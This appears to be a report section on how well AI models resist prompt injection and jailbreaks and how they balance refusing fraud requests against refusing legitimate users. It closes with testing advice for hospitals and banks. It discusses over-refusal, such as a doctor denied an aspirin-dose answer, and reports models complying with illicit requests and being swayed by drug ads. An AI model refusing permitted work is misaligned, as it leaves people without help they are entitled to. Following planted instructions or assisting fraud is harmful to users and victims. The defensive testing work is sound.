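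On the fixed test, an attacker with 15 attempts had a 2.0% chance of success against Opus 5, compared with 16.5% against Muse Spark, the most resistant model from another company, and 20.0% against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Anthropic has an interest in this comparison, but the UK and US governments' AI testing bodies helped to build the benchmark, and the Claude models ran without extra safeguards. Opus 5.5, the next model in the series, did about as well as Opus 5 or better on every prompt injection test in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026).

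Outside researchers also find that known attacks have become much less effective, while adaptive ones still work. *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) tested Opus 4.8, Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 with 7,826 harmful goals, counting an attack as successful only if at least four of five AI judges agreed. The models resisted most attacks, including almost all those that disguised a request with fixed tricks, and most of the successful attacks were adaptive. *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (2026) found the same for planted text, using groups of AI agents that worked together on new attacks. PromptArmor's *FrontierBreach* reports successful injections during business tasks, such as analysing a bond portfolio, against leading models from every provider, though PromptArmor is a security company with a commercial interest in the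 problem.

The results for fraud are less reassuring. Anthropic gave Opus 5 a fixed set of 112 harmful computer tasks without extra safeguards. It refused 93.75% of them, compared with 81.70% for Opus 4.8, and improved most on tasks such as producing fraudulent documents and compiling information about private individuals. The test did not let the attacker reword a refused request. The later Opus 5.5 refused a smaller share of malicious requests in agent tests than any other model Anthropic compared, so a newer model can resist planted text better yet refuse a dishonest user less often.

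*Large language models' complicit responses to illicit instructions across socio-legal contexts* tested ten widely used models on a wider range of crimes. Most responded safely to fewer than 70% of requests that were illicit under US law. GPT-4o, by then an old model, responded safely to about 57%.

### Refusing people with good reasons

Realistic practice emails look like real attacks, which is a problem for both fraud trainers and their filters. Anthropic found that many of Opus 5's remaining failures involved requests presented as mock-ups, fiction or role-play. Training the model to be stricter with these would stop some fraudsters but also some crime novelists. Goh and colleagues note that safeguards may reject a question about the lethal dose of aspirin, but a doctor treating an overdose may need the answer immediately.

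Anthropic's figures show how a company can trade one error for the other. On sensitive but legitimate requests, Opus 5 refused 0.09% through the API without a system prompt and 0.47% in the consumer app, where the system prompt includes safety instructions. Harmful answers to harmful requests fell from 3.66% to 1.46%. The app therefore refused an extra 0.38% of legitimate requests and stopped an extra 2.20% of harmful answers. The two numbers are equal when legitimate sensitive requests outnumber harmful ones by

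2.20 / 0.38 ≈ 6 to 1

Above that ratio, the app turns away more than one legitimate user for each harmful answer it prevents. That may still be worthwhile, because a novelist can often reword a request in a minute, while a fraud victim may lose her savings. But refusing a doctor in an emergency could be the more serious mistake.

These percentages are averages over 16 subjects and seven languages. A fraud trainer who routinely asks for phishing emails could be refused far more often than a typical user, and the averages would hardly show it.

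The trade-off also appears between models. In a test of coding requests, Anthropic's Sonnet 5 refused 92.37% of malicious requests and completed 91.55% of legitimate ones. Opus 5 refused fewer malicious requests, 89.00%, but completed 99.82% of legitimate ones. The test used only 61 requests of each kind, each repeated ten times, so the three-point difference in refusals is less certain than the eight-point difference in completions.

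According to its *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1, Anthropic still accepts some false alarms from its cybersecurity classifiers. It offers the same model with looser restrictions, as Mythos 5.1, to organisations it has vetted. Vetting uses information that the text of a request can't provide. A bank could similarly give its fraud trainers a separate tool with individual logins and records of every request. This solution favours large employers, because a novelist who works alone has nobody to vouch for her.

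### What to test before deployment

A hospital or bank should test the finished product, with its own system prompt, filters and documents, because the same model can behave very differently in another product. The first tests should cover ordinary tasks. *PIArena* (2026), a platform for comparing defences against prompt injection, scores each defence on how well the system still does its intended task and how many attacks succeed. Goh and colleagues advise hospitals to use local cases, such as triage examples that match the patients a department actually sees. The test cases should include requests that an overly strict filter might refuse, like the aspirin question.

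Testers should then ask for each unwanted result in several ways: directly, as role-play, as fiction, with a claim of authority, and through a leading question from an honest customer. A tester who used only direct requests would have given Gemini a perfect score in the health tests of November 2025. Feier, Kocaman and colleagues tested 11 systems on 690 clinical scenarios, which they altered to put the systems under pressure. Hospitals could use their paper, *A Multi-Domain Red Teaming Framework for Safety, Robustness, and Fairness Evaluation*, as a model.

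Testers should repeat each request in new conversations, because one run is not enough. In the study of safety reminders, the models gave the same type of answer in all ten runs in only 80.4% of cases, and in some of the others they switched between safe and harmful choices. Testers should also continue after a refusal, as a determined user would. They can't reliably calculate how often such a user would succeed from the success rate of single attempts. On the fixed injection test, 3.1% of single attempts succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol. If attempts were independent, at least one of 15 would succeed 38% of the time, but the measured rate was 20%.

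The number of runs should depend on the harm. To be 95% confident that the failure rate is below *p*, a tester who sees no failures needs about

*n* = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − *p*) ≈ 3 / *p*

independent runs. That is about 300 for a limit of 1% and 3,000 for 0.1%. A hospital may accept the first limit for an answer about visiting hours but not for one about a drug's dose.

To defend against planted text, the institution first needs a list of everything the assistant can read, including payment descriptions, uploaded files, calendar entries and old clinical notes. Testers should place harmless instructions in each and check whether the assistant follows them. They should also plant false statements that contain no instruction, since a filter for commands will miss those. Mount Sinai's researchers suggest using their invented medical terms for this.

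Medical chatbots are worth testing separately for the influence of advertising. *AI chatbot treatment recommendations are swayed by drug ads* (Shryock, 2026) reports an experiment with 12 models and 33 physician-written cases, in which a clearly labelled drug advertisement raised the share of answers choosing that drug from 35% to 47.6%. A hospital can check for this effect by running the same cases with and without the advertisement.

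At least some of the testers should be outsiders with enough time to adapt to the defences. The people who review the assistant's work need testing as well. If a hospital slips 20 drafts with known errors into a month's discharge letters and clinicians approve 12 of them, human review is much weaker than the written procedure suggests.

Goh and colleagues recommend starting with a few clearly limited functions before a wider launch. The institution should decide beforehand which test results would stop the launch, and who can switch the assistant off afterwards. It should also repeat the tests whenever the model, system prompt or filters change, since DPD's chatbot swore the day after an update.
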